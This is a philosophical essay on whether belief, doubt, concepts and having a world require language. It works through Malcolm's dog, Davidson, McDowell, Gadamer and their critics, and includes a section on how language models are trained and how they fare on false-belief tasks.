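# Language, Concepts and Having a World: What Words Do for Thought in Humans, Animals and Language Models

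## What it means to have a world, a belief and a doubt

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thought requires language. Some hold that only a creature with a language can believe or doubt anything, and that only such a creature has a world, meaning a reality it can think about as being one way or another, rather than just surroundings that affect its needs. Others hold that animals and infants can perceive and believe things without words, and that language refines these existing abilities. For most of the dispute's history, the hard cases were creatures with senses and needs but no language. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard cases for the opposite reason. They have a great deal of language, but they got it largely from text rather than from living among the things the text describes.

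The philosopher Norman Malcolm gave a much-discussed example in *Thoughtless Brutes*, an essay from the early 1970s. A dog chases a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak. People watching from a window say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm holds that they may well be right. The philosopher Donald Davidson quotes the story in *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his essay *Rational Animals*, to argue that a creature without language has no beliefs.

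According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Malcolm held that the dog thinks that the cat is in the tree but cannot entertain the thought that the cat is there. To entertain the thought, the dog would have to be aware of its own awareness, and Malcolm agreed that this would require language.

### What the dog and the watcher can get wrong

Everyone agrees that Malcolm's dog has gone wrong at the foot of the oak, but they disagree about the kind of mistake, because an action can go wrong without a false belief behind it. Murphy, in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, gives the example of the hammer orchid, whose lip looks so much like a female wasp that male wasps mate with it. On Murphy's reading, the wasp has no mistaken belief because it has no belief at all. A man fooled by a plant that looked like a woman could have a false belief. The dog could be like either,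 and its behaviour at the tree does not obviously show which.

Couto (2022) separates the claim that ascribing a belief to an animal helps us explain what it does from the claim that the animal literally has the belief. One can accept the first and stay undecided about the second, so the fact that talk of a dog's beliefs works well doesn't settle whether the dog has them.

A person at the window who also missed the swerve would make the same mistake as the dog, but she could make others too. She could be wrong about the species of the tree, about whose cat it is, and in thinking that the dog has beliefs. If the tree is really an elm, she is wrong to call it an oak, but it is hard to see that the dog has made that mistake. When she spots the cat in the maple, she can say that she was wrong to think it was in the oak. The dog will presumably run to the maple when it spots the cat, and philosophers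 disagree about whether it is then correcting a belief or simply responding to a new sight.

Suppose instead that the dog stops barking, sniffs about and looks back towards the maple. It seems uncertain. Uncertainty comes in degrees and can guide behaviour, and an animal might be uncertain without having any beliefs about its own beliefs. Doubt is more specific, because it means treating something one believes, or might believe, as possibly false. The person at the window can doubt that the cat is in the oak while still staring at it. It is unclear whether the dog's hesitation ever amounts to doubt in this sense.

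### The same story told to a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". During pretraining, developers feed the network text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. At each point the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Given "To be or not to", the network might then favour "be", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called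 attention lets the numbers representing one token take up information from other tokens. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in a sentence about a student who chose a class because it was easy. After pretraining, a model is good at continuing a text but bad at following instructions.

Developers therefore train the model further. They give it sample requests with good answers, then use people's ratings of its outputs to steer it towards the kinds of answer people prefer. They also train so-called reasoning models on problems, so that these models write out intermediate steps before replying. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, so it is not a filter that can be detached. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The product around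 it may add search, databases and other tools, whose results go back into the model's input. Many current systems also take in images and audio, which gives them a sort of contact with things. Text-only models lack this contact.

If we tell such a model Malcolm's story and ask where the dog thinks the cat is, the expected answer is the oak. "The maple" would be a mistake about what the dog believes, and psychologists test for this mistake with the false-belief task. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. The object is then moved, and the child has to say where the person will look for it. Researchers later gave versions of the task to language models. Keller and Eisenmann describe one study in which GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written stories as six-year-old children do. They also describe work by Ullman on the older GPT-3.5. In one of his stories, a person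 finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model could handle that version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it often failed to account for the person now being able to see the popcorn.

These models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the explanation for their errors is still of interest. Pi and colleagues, whose work Keller and Eisenmann also report, found that many of the errors disappeared once the story spelled out what a person can see through a transparent bag. The models' apparent mistakes about a person's belief were often mistakes about how transparent bags work.

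Other mistakes are harder to classify. Malcolm's cat may never have existed, in which case a model that says the cat went up the maple is right about the story but neither right nor wrong about a real yard. Now suppose a neighbour types in a report of a real chase but misremembers the tree. The model's answer will be false of the yard. A human friend who read the same message would give a false answer for the same reason, although the friend could walk over and look. But the falsity of the model's answer shows very little about the model, since a misprinted timetable is also false and nobody thinks the timetable has made a mistake about the trains.

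### Content, attitudes and concepts

The watcher's belief and the model's sentence both seem to be about a cat and a tree, and perhaps whatever is going on in the dog does too. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which has no special connection with intending to do something. The intentional content of a thought, perception or sentence is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being.

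A belief depends on how the believer thinks of a thing, as well as on which thing it is. To adapt an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals and was also the first postmaster general of the United States, yet someone can believe that Franklin invented them while denying that the first postmaster general did. A report of a belief may aim only to identify the thing the belief is about (philosophers call this a *de re* report) or also to capture how the believer thinks of it (a *de dicto* report). It is hard to give a *de dicto* report of the dog's belief. The oak might also be the oldest tree in sight, and it is unclear what would make it true that the dog thinks of it as an oak rather than as the oldest tree in sight. Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, regards this as the only objection to animal belief that nobody has rebutted: if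 nothing counts as an animal's believing one specific thing rather than another, then ascribing beliefs to it is empty.

A state that has content can also be in error. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog. Flies trigger a state in the frog's nervous system, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for "fly or bee", and the frog would never misrepresent anything. A theory of content therefore has to explain why responding to the bee is a mistake. Many theories appeal to the state's function, which is to detect whatever evolution or learning selected it to detect.

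People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, which is something that can be true or false. One person believes that the cat went up the oak, while others hope, fear or doubt that it did. These are called propositional attitudes. Belief has a special place among them because it aims at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who closes their eyes and vividly pictures railway tracks converging in the distance without believing that they converge.

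Someone can deny that dogs have such attitudes without regarding dogs as stupid or mechanical. According to *Davidson on Believers*, Davidson's thesis allows for animals to have other kinds of cognitive capacities. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, traces the dispute to our concept of belief and whether it properly applies to animals, rather than to gaps in our knowledge of them, which would mean that observing more dogs will not settle it.

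A concept is an ability that a thinker uses in many different thoughts. Someone with the concept of a tree can think that the cat is in the tree, that the tree is taller than the house, or that there are no trees on the moon. Philosophers disagree about what else having a concept requires. On an undemanding view, a dog that reliably tells trees from lampposts and treats them differently has at least a simple concept of a tree. Davidson thinks that a creature cannot think of something as a tree unless it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He says there is no fixed list of these beliefs. Many disagreements about what dogs or language models can think start with disagreement about how much a concept requires.

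Finally, the timetable has content only because people use and interpret it. Philosophers call this derived content. The ink marks on Malcolm's page are about a cat because readers of English take them that way. Original content is content that a state has without anyone interpreting it or using it as a sign. The watcher's belief about the cat is a typical example, since she would be wrong about the maple even if nobody ever learned what she thought.

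Content is not derived merely because it was learned from other people. A child learns the word "oak" from her parents, but her later belief that the cat is in the oak is still her own. So learning nearly everything from human writing does not settle whether a language model's content is derived. The answer may also differ between the sentences a model produces and its internal states. The sentences might have only derived content while some of the internal states have content of their own, or the reverse.

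### What language might do for concepts

Writers on this subject often shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that language causes us to have certain concepts. Few people would have the concept of a maple, let alone of a mortgage, if nobody had ever talked to them. This claim is about how we acquired our concepts, so it allows that another creature might acquire some of the same ones differently, or manage with simpler ones.

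The claim that language is necessary for any concepts at all is far bolder. On this view, a dog that chases a cat round a tree has no concept of either. Other positions fall in between. Wittgenstein, as Murphy reports, allowed that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not that it can expect its master to beat it tomorrow. One can hold that thinking about tomorrow requires language but thinking about a beating does not. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) uses "lingualism" for the view that animals without language have no thoughts, and "mentalism" for the view that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He defends an intermediate position, on which animals can have simple thoughts. A lingualist need not claim that every thought depends on a sentence that expresses it. Davidson expressly denies that claim, although he holds that a creature must have a language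 to think anything.

If language is sufficient for concepts, then anyone who has mastered the word "oak", and can tell what being an oak implies and rules out, has the concept, even if they have never seen or climbed an oak. This does not follow from the claim that language is necessary for concepts, since concepts might also require something else. The sufficiency claim is easier to accept if mastery includes applying the word to trees in view, but a model trained on text alone would then have a harder time meeting the condition.

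The dog and the language model therefore test different claims. A dog with concepts would refute the claim that language is necessary for concepts, and a model that had mastered language but still lacked concepts would refute the claim that language is sufficient. Neither result would bear on the other claim, and neither would refute the claim about causes.

### A world of its own

People use the word "world" just as loosely. They say that a dog lives in a world of smells, that a novelist creates a world, and that an AI system has a world model. Only some of these remarks conflict with the idea that we all live in the same world.

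On the most extreme reading, a world of one's own is a set of facts that hold for one creature and nobody else. If the dog had a world in this sense, and in that world the cat was up the oak, then the dog would not be wrong, no matter what the watchers saw or where the cat turned up.

A point of view on the common world is more modest. The dog follows a scent that the watchers cannot detect, and only they can name the trees, but the same oak and maple stand in the yard for all of them. If the dog is mistaken, it is mistaken about those trees, which is why somebody at the window can notice.

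An internal model, by contrast, is a set of states inside a creature or machine whose arrangement corresponds to the arrangement of things outside, and which the creature or machine uses to work out what to do or expect. The map in a car's navigation system is a rough analogy. Such a model is part of the common world, and it can be inaccurate or incomplete. Pi and colleagues found fault with world models in this sense when they traced errors in the false-belief stories to what the systems had failed to work out about transparent bags. An engineer who reports that a network contains a world model is making a claim about its internal states, and someone could accept that claim while denying that the network has any point of view.

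## The view that language turns an environment into a world

The contrast between an environment and a world owes much to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who tried to describe an animal's surroundings as they matter to the animal. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he describes what a single oak is to different creatures. For a forester it is a quantity of timber. A little girl sees a frightening face in its gnarled bark. A fox has its den among the roots, an owl shelters in the branches, and an ant hunts over the bark as if over hills and valleys. Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for environment, to mean the part of its surroundings that a creature can perceive and act on.

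Uexküll's most famous case is the tick. A female tick hangs on a twig until she detects butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she crawls about until she reaches a patch with little hair, where she burrows in to feed. Nothing else about the mammal makes any difference to her. Uexküll thought that people are in the same position, though with a far richer *Umwelt*, and he compared each creature's *Umwelt* to a soap bubble around it.

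The philosopher Martin Heidegger admired Uexküll's earlier work but thought it missed a difference in kind between people and other animals. In lectures at Freiburg in 1929–30, he proposed that a stone is worldless, an animal is poor in world and a human being is world-forming. A stone on a path touches the ground, but nothing is there for it. A lizard basking on a rock has sought the rock out and will look for it again if someone moves the lizard away. So the rock is there for the lizard in some way, but Heidegger denies that it is there *as* a rock, a thing with a nature of its own that the lizard could wonder about.

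Heidegger's main evidence is an experiment on a bee. The experimenter set the bee in front of more honey than it could drink and cut off its abdomen while it was drinking, and the bee kept drinking as the honey flowed out behind it. Heidegger concludes that the bee never registers the honey as something present and that the food holds it captive. This may be right about bees, but it is weak evidence for a thesis about all animals. A dog that looks up from its bowl at a noise does not seem captive in the same way. In these lectures, Heidegger also traces the difference to the ability to take something as something rather than to language, because he thinks true or false statements depend on that ability.

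### Gadamer on language and distance

Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer did hold that language turns an environment into a world. In *Truth and Method* (1975), he argues that having a world means being free enough from what one encounters to present it to oneself as it is, and that this capacity is the same as the capacity for language. In his view, all living things except humans are embedded in their environments and remain just as dependent on them however far they travel. A person can take up what he calls a "free, distanced orientation" towards the environment without leaving home.

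He explains the distance by comparing animal calls with human statements. A call makes other members of the species behave in a certain way, while a statement presents a matter of fact, which people can consider, dispute or reword. Matters of fact also have a negative side, since to be one thing is to not be another. The watcher in Malcolm's story can say that the cat is *not* in the oak, though the yard contains nothing corresponding to this that could press on her needs as a smell or a noise does. Gadamer thinks we are free even in how we name things, which is why there are so many human languages.

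Gadamer took from the linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that every language is a view of the world, but he denied that it shuts its speakers in, as one of Uexküll's bubbles would. Someone who learns a foreign language gains a new standpoint on what she already knew, and she can do so only because the foreign texts bear on things she is familiar with. Gadamer describes the world as "the common ground, trodden by none and recognized by all" who talk to one another.

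Gadamer describes the difference between an environment and a world well but does little to show that language creates it. Someone could agree that statements let us stand back from things and still think that an animal can stand back a little without them. People might even have learned to make statements because they could already stand back. John McDowell, who adopts Gadamer's contrast in *Mind and World* (1994), offers an argument that language creates the difference.

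### McDowell's argument

McDowell restated the argument in a 1999 lecture in Münster, which opens *Reason and Nature*, edited by Willaschek (2000). He begins by asking how our thinking can be about reality at all, even when it is wrong. This question comes before any question about knowledge. The watcher's belief that the cat is in the maple is about the yard only if the state of the yard can make it correct or incorrect. Because the yard affects her through her senses, McDowell infers that her experience must be able to count for or against her belief.

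Experience must do more than cause her belief that the cat is in the maple if it is to justify it. Hypnosis could cause the same belief, and though we would not blame her for it, she would have no reason for it. If experience only caused our beliefs, McDowell says, it would give us excuses for them but never justify them. Donald Davidson accepts that experience only causes beliefs and holds that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". McDowell objects that beliefs which answer only to one another do not seem to be about anything beyond themselves. This objection is the weakest part of his case. Pietroski (1996) points out that Davidson has a detailed theory on which most of a person's beliefs must be true, and that anyone who accepts it has little reason to worry that our beliefs are not about the world.

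McDowell next argues that an experience can justify a belief only if it already has conceptual content. One thing justifies another by implying it or making it probable, he says, and only things with conceptual content stand in such relations. A bare impact on the senses would be like a dent in a wax tablet, which supports no conclusion by itself. Someone might work out from the dent's shape what had made it, but her reason would then be a fact *about* the dent, which she would have to grasp in thought. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the mistake of treating a bare impact on the senses as though it could justify a belief "the Myth of the Given". On McDowell's view, when the watcher sees that the cat is in the maple, her experience has the same content as the judgment that the cat is in the maple.

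McDowell distinguishes seeing from judging. When a person judges, she exercises her concepts and makes up her mind, but when she sees, the same concepts come into operation without her choosing. In his terms, experience actualizes conceptual capacities but does not exercise them. Pietroski mentions McDowell's example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who has measured the lines can refuse to believe what she sees, but she cannot make them look equal.

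She still has some responsibility for the concepts that shape her experience. In one of his replies, McDowell imagines a man who used to experience certain women in Salem as witches and later reproaches himself for it. He could not choose how the women struck him at the time, but he can conclude that he should never have had a concept that worked that way. On McDowell's model of what it means to have concepts, they are always open to criticism, even when they operate without our control.

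McDowell places concepts in what Sellars called the space of reasons. To put something there is to make sense of it through the reasons for or against it. We can explain why the watcher thinks the cat is in the maple by giving her reason, which is that she saw its tail there. We can also explain how light from the tail affected her retina, which shows how what happened follows from general laws. McDowell thinks that both explanations can be true and that neither reduces to the other. He also rejects the assumption that only the second kind is about nature. People learn to respond to reasons through an ordinary upbringing, so he calls this ability second nature, meaning that it is natural to them in the way a deeply rooted habit is.

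Language comes in at this point. Sellars glossed the space of reasons as the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", and McDowell takes this to imply that we enter it by acquiring command of a language. In *Mind and World* he adds that a language stores a tradition's accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what. A child who learns one does not pick up a single concept at a time. To see that there is a cat in the maple, she needs a great deal of background knowledge about cats, trees and seeing, just as much of that knowledge depends in turn on what people have observed. (Robert Brandom builds a rival account on the same passages of Sellars, in which experience has no such role.)

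If only experience with conceptual content can make facts available as reasons, and having concepts requires having a language, then only a creature with a language has a world in view. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, quotes McDowell as saying that human beings "are born mere animals" and that upbringing turns them into thinkers and agents. Animals and infants are still sensitive to what is around them. McDowell, much like Gadamer, describes their surroundings as a series of problems and opportunities that arise from their biological needs.

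This view can seem to make the world depend on our minds, and Willaschek, in his contribution to the volume, doubts whether McDowell can avoid that conclusion. McDowell replies that we can understand a fact only as something that someone could truly think, and thinking only as thinking about how things are, so neither idea comes first. The oak was there before anyone could think about it, and there may be facts that no human being could ever perceive. Still, our idea of a thinker begins with ourselves and the people we can talk to, and extends to any being with whom we can imagine mutual understanding.

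### Whether language does any work

Most of this argument does not concern language. It moves from beliefs to reasons, and from reasons to conceptual content, and it would apply equally to a creature that had concepts but never spoke. The link to language depends on Sellars's words "what one says". McDowell offers some further support in the lecture when he follows Peter Geach in modelling the way concepts combine in a judgement on the way words combine in a statement. But this model does not show that only speakers judge, and McDowell adds that people need not express their judgements in language.

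Pietroski complains that by "acquiring a language" McDowell turns out to mean acquiring whatever it takes to be at home in the space of reasons. It is then true but uninformative to say that we get into that space by learning a language. If McDowell means language in the linguist's sense, a system of sounds, grammar and meanings, then the claim is informative but he has given no reason to believe it. Pietroski observes that linguists had learned a great deal about such systems in the previous forty years without explaining much about how an animal becomes rational. And the fact that dogs and chimpanzees do not talk shows that they lack concepts only if we have already decided that concepts come from a spoken tradition.

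He also doubts that we owe reason to our upbringing. Puberty needs a decent diet and comes years after birth, but nobody thinks children learn it from their culture. Reason might likewise develop at a certain age mainly because of our genes. He says that how much genes and upbringing each contribute is an empirical question.

Three years later McDowell made the same comparison himself, in reply to other critics. He wrote that becoming responsive to reasons is like acquiring secondary sexual characteristics, since both are part of normal human maturation. He meant only to show that there is nothing spooky about reason, and he declined to explain in detail how upbringing produces it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks reason must be supernatural if natural laws do not explain it. But it does not answer Pietroski's complaint, and may strengthen it, because puberty does not need a teacher.

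Even the more limited aim faces an objection. McDowell wants to distinguish his view from the kind of Platonism on which we detect reasons with a special non-natural power. In *Human Nature?*, a 1996 review of the book, Wright asks why a believer in such a power could not agree that it takes an ordinary upbringing to awaken it. If she can agree, then pointing out that upbringing is ordinary does not rule out her view.

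McDowell later conceded that animals can have second nature too, as when a trained dog rolls over on the command "Roll over". He sees no important difference between this behaviour and a dog's pricking up its ears or chasing a squirrel, apart from how the dog acquired it. What matters to him is whether a creature's second nature includes responding to reasons as reasons. He also admitted that in *Mind and World* he had contrasted the space of reasons with natural law as though these were the only two options, and that laws are a poor way to make sense of much of what animals do. This concession is sensible, because a dog chasing a squirrel is not like a planet in orbit. But he then needs a separate argument that whatever makes sense of the dog's behaviour is not a simple kind of reason.

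### What animals perceive

Wright finds the view hardest to accept for pain. According to McDowell, we cannot subtract the concepts from a person's experience and suppose that an animal has what is left, because that would be another version of the Given. So a creature without concepts cannot be in a state just like seeing a tree except that it lacks the concept of a tree. Wright argues that the same reasoning rules out a state just like pain in a creature that lacks the concept of pain. Yet we ordinarily think that a baby can hurt exactly as we do without having any concept of hurting, and that a pain is nothing more than what it is like for the one who has it.

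McDowell replies in the book that he is not treating animals as automata. Pain and fear are ways in which an environment affects an animal, and an animal can certainly feel them. But he refuses to describe its feelings as the common core of ours. Wright says this does not persuade him. Denying a common core does seem a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of how beliefs are justified.

In replies to his critics in 1998, McDowell made clear that he accepts that animals perceive objects. A dog can see a cat, follow it round a tree and lose sight of it. But on his view, the dog cannot take in the fact that the cat is behind the tree as a possible reason for believing one thing and giving up another. Accepting that animals perceive objects makes his thesis more plausible and also narrower. The dog perceives the same cat and tree as a human watcher does, so having no world cannot mean having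 contact only with its own needs or sensations. It now means having no access to facts as reasons, and whether the dog has even a simple belief about where the cat went depends on whether beliefs require that access.

Wright proposes a way to keep most of McDowell's account of justification without the trouble over animals. He suggests that the same experience I have of my desk could have occurred in me before I had the concept of a desk, or any concept at all. It would still have been an experience that a person with the right concepts can only take as an experience of a desk. I would then need concepts to use the experience as a reason, but not to have it. Wright points out that McDowell already treats facts this way, as things that a suitable thinker could think but that exist even if nobody thinks them, and asks why experience should be different.

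He also doubts that perception justifies belief the way premises justify a conclusion. If I have good reason to think my eyesight is working properly, that might be enough to justify what I come to believe by looking, without anything further whose content has to match my belief's. If he is right, we can't infer that perception has conceptual content from the fact that it justifies belief. This is the more damaging of his two suggestions, but he develops it less. It still needs an account of why a particular look justifies a belief about a maple rather than one about an oak.

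### Experience without propositions

McDowell later gave up part of the argument. In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), he says he was wrong to assume that experience has propositional content, the kind we state with a whole sentence. He says he was also wrong to assume that the content of an experience includes everything the experience lets us know without inference.

His example is a birdwatcher who sees a cardinal and knows at once that it is one. On his old view, her experience would have had the content that the bird is a cardinal. On his new view, her experience just presents the bird, with its shape, colour and position, and she knows it is a cardinal because she can recognise cardinals. Someone who could not tell a cardinal from a robin might have the bird in view in the same way. Both of them know something by looking, but only the birdwatcher knows that the bird is a cardinal.

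McDowell still calls the content of experience conceptual, and he borrows Kant's word "intuition" for an experience of this sort. An intuition presents a scene as a whole, without dividing it into separate claims. A person may have no word for a feature of the scene, such as an odd shade of red, but she can pick it out and name it. According to McDowell, every aspect of the experience already has a form that lets her do this, whether or not she ever does. This bears on the objection that we see finer differences than our concepts can capture. It also bears on Hubert Dreyfus's objection that skilled action has a content we must translate before we can think it, a claim Bergamin (2016) defends.

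The new view fits ordinary life better, since we see plenty of things that we could not put into words on the spot. But it weakens the argument that led to it. McDowell had inferred that experience is conceptual because only a content that can imply another, or make it probable, can justify a belief. Seeing a bird does not supply a content of that kind. If it can still entitle the birdwatcher to a judgement, then an experience can justify a judgement without being propositional, and one may wonder why it has to be conceptual. McDowell answers that her experience belongs to a creature that can judge, and that the same capacities give her experience and her judgements their unity. But he accepts that the dog can see the bird too, so the whole difference between them now rests on the claim that her seeing has a form that the dog's lacks.

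### Reason added or reason transforming

Matthew Boyle has done the most to defend that claim. In "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016), he distinguishes two ways of understanding the old definition of a human being as a rational animal. According to an additive theory, we perceive and want things just as other animals do, and we have a further ability to reflect on and correct our perceptions and desires. According to a transformative theory, which Boyle favours, having reason changes what it is for us to perceive and to want. On this view, a person and a dog both really perceive, but in different ways, and the person's perception is not a complete animal perception with something added.

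Wright's proposal is additive in this sense, and Boyle has two objections to additive theories, both of which he compares to well-known difficulties for Descartes's division of a person into mind and body. The first concerns how perception and reason interact. If perception gives us only what it gives a dog, then our reason has to work with material that is foreign to it, and it is hard to see how such material could be a reason for anything. The second concerns unity. An additive theory seems to describe an animal with a supervisor, and it has to explain why the animal that sees the cat and the thinker who judges that the cat is there are the same subject.

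The objection about interaction is a new version of McDowell's point about the dent, and someone who was not convinced by that point need not be convinced by this one. Wright would say that experience is not foreign to reason, because its nature already limits how a thinker can conceptualise it. The objection about unity is more interesting, but it may require too much unity. One body digests and breathes without either process transforming the other, and a defender of the additive view could say that perception and thought belong to one subject because they guide one life. The transformative theory has its own difficulty, because it must explain why people and dogs are so alike when they duck under a branch or follow a moving cat with their eyes. Boyle can say that human and animal perception are two species of one general kind, but he must then explain what they have in common without reintroducing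 the shared core he set out to avoid.

### The case of infants

Human infants are a harder test for this view than dogs, because infants will learn language and so, on this view, come to have a world. A child who is learning the word "cat" has to see cats, follow her father's gaze to the right animal, and notice when he corrects her. If she could perceive a cat only by using concepts she gets from language, she could never start learning the word. Bakhurst reports that views like McDowell's typically describe a child learning her first language in stages. She first conforms to correct practice without grasping any reason for it, then gradually understands more, and finally masters the practice as something she can justify.

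This account isn't circular once McDowell allows that creatures without language perceive objects, because the child can start with the kind of perception that a dog has. But she must then use that perception to distinguish the cat from the sofa it is sitting on, keep track of the cat when it moves, and connect it with the sound her father makes. The more of this she can do before she has any concepts, the harder it is to see why her perception must become different in kind when she learns to talk.

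A child partway through learning language is also an awkward case for this view. Suppose a child with twenty words says "cat" when she sees a small dog, hears "no, dog", and says "dog" the next time. She cannot give a reason for either word, yet she already treats one of them as wrong. McDowell can say that she is entering the space of reasons and need not arrive on any particular day, just as puberty doesn't happen on a particular day. That seems right, and a gradual change can end in a real difference. But if the change is gradual, it is hard to be confident that a creature just short of language has none of what language is supposed to bring.

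Wright's view leaves less to explain, because the child sees the cat in much the same way throughout and gains only the ability to use what she sees as a reason. McDowell would object that, on this view, her earlier experiences could not have been reasons for her, but Wright can agree and still insist that they were experiences of a cat.

McDowell also writes that it is not even clearly intelligible to suppose that a creature might be *born* at home in the space of reasons. Pietroski says he does not see why this would be unintelligible. Such a creature would be very unlike us, and we might struggle to explain how it came to grasp what counts as a reason. But if the idea makes sense, then human beings come to have a world by learning a language, and it remains open whether some other creature could come to have one without language.

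## Davidson's argument that belief and doubt need language

McDowell leaves some room for animals to have simple beliefs, provided that beliefs do not require access to reasons, but Donald Davidson leaves none. In *Pensamento e fala*, the Portuguese translation of his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk", Davidson (2013) holds that only a creature that can interpret someone else's speech has thoughts, by which he means all propositional attitudes, including belief, hope and doubt. His 1982 essay "Rational Animals" gives the version of the argument that most of his critics discuss. He adds in a footnote that he sees no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts than to those with them.

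Together, the two essays contain roughly this argument:

1. A creature has one belief only if it has many others, most of them true.
2. A creature with that many beliefs must be open to surprise, which involves coming to believe that something it believed was false.
3. Surprise of this kind requires the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be mistaken.
4. A creature can get that concept only by communicating in language.
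5. So a creature without language has no beliefs. Since the other attitudes depend on beliefs, it does not hope for anything or doubt anything either.

Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and admits that a critic could challenge his reasoning at several points.

### Why one belief needs others

Someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must believe many other things about guns, for example that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object. Davidson holds that these surrounding beliefs make the thought a thought about a gun. The beliefs must also mostly fit together logically. If someone claimed to believe that the gun was loaded and the door was locked, but denied that the door was locked, we would wonder what she believed, or whether she understood the words.

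Davidson applies this even to ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cold bodies that circle a hot star, and he asks whether people who believed none of this were thinking about the earth at all. He does not insist on an answer, but a natural reply is that they were thinking about the ground they stood on and were wrong about its shape. If so, a believer may need a smaller network of beliefs than Davidson suggests.

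The oak in Malcolm's example of the dog is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, or the tree it climbed last time, and we could find out by asking her. Davidson finds it hard even to make sense of the question whether the dog believes one of these things and not the others. He thinks the problem remains if we give a *de re* report and say only that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. Such a report doesn't tell us how the dog thinks of the tree, but it still implies that the dog thinks of it in some way. If we then suggest that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, we have to ask what else the dog believes about trees.

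Behaviour alone does not settle such questions even for people. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson imagines a man who takes an apple rather than a pear. The man might prefer red things to yellow ones, or whatever is on his left, or whichever fruit he thinks costs more. Repeating the choice in different circumstances would rule out some of these explanations, but we would still have to know which choices he regards as the same, and we can usually find that out by asking him.

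Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, suggests getting round the problem by describing the dog's belief with the whole class of sentences that fit its behaviour, although each sentence by itself credits the dog with too much sophistication. "A cat went up that tree" and "a furry animal with pointed ears went up that oak" fit equally well, but "the cat has turned into an acorn" does not. The fact that several sentences fit doesn't show that the dog has no belief, just as the different numbers Celsius and Fahrenheit give for the same temperature don't show that there is no temperature. Davidson himself uses this comparison to explain how two different interpretations of a person can be equally good, so he can hardly object to it.

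A follower of Davidson could answer that we know how to convert one temperature scale into the other, whereas each sentence about the dog brings in further beliefs about cats, oaks or ears, which nobody knows how to convert. The difference is real, but it seems to show that the dog's belief is less specific than ours, not that the dog has no belief.

Davidson concludes from this only that there probably cannot be *much* thought without language. He accepts that we successfully explain what dogs do by giving them beliefs and desires, often with no better explanation available. But he points out that someone ignorant of engineering might explain what a heat-seeking missile does by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Even if this were the best explanation the person had, it would be false, since the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. Davidson grants that a dog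 is much less like a missile than like a person, so the comparison shows only that a useful explanation can be false. To show that such explanations are false of dogs, he needs a condition for belief that dogs cannot meet.

### The coin in the pocket

Davidson argues that a believer must have the concept of belief. In his example, a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties it and finds no coin. The man is surprised, which Davidson distinguishes from being merely startled. Surprise takes more than having a belief and then losing it, because the man has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now. He therefore comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.

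According to Davidson, the concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be correct or incorrect, depending on how things are. The man was right only if there was a coin in the pocket, whatever he thought. His surprise shows that he has the idea of a reality independent of his beliefs. Davidson then claims that nobody could have enough beliefs to have any at all without being open to surprises of this kind.

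Davidson tests the idea on a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a superdog from another planet, hatches alone on earth and has no language and no contact with anyone. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that he cannot hammer it out. He tries again more slowly, with the same result, then paces about and sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them *if* he is surprised, but complains that Weiss's vocabulary begs the question. The complaint is fair, but it is hard to retell those fifteen minutes so that Arthur is merely startled rather than surprised. Davidson's theory requires such a retelling because Arthur has never talked to anyone.

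Losing a belief is also different from believing that one was wrong. Someone could believe that the coin is in her pocket, see that the pocket is empty, and from then on believe that it is empty, without thinking about her earlier belief. Davidson recognises this difference, which is why he says that surprise takes a further step, but he does not explain why every believer must be able to take that step. Ludwig complains that Davidson simply appeals to intuition. Ludwig notes that some child psychologists think children who have begun to talk go through a stage at which they cannot recognise that they had a false belief. If the psychologists are right, these children have language and beliefs but cannot be surprised in Davidson's sense. Ludwig adds that an all-knowing being could never be surprised either, and it would be odd to conclude that it believes nothing.

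A Davidsonian has a good reply that the all-knowing being makes no mistakes but can understand what a mistake would be, and perhaps that is enough. According to Couto, Davidson seems to have dropped the appeal to surprise in later papers and relied directly on the concept of belief. But he had used surprise to support the claim that believers need that concept, so without it he needs some other support.

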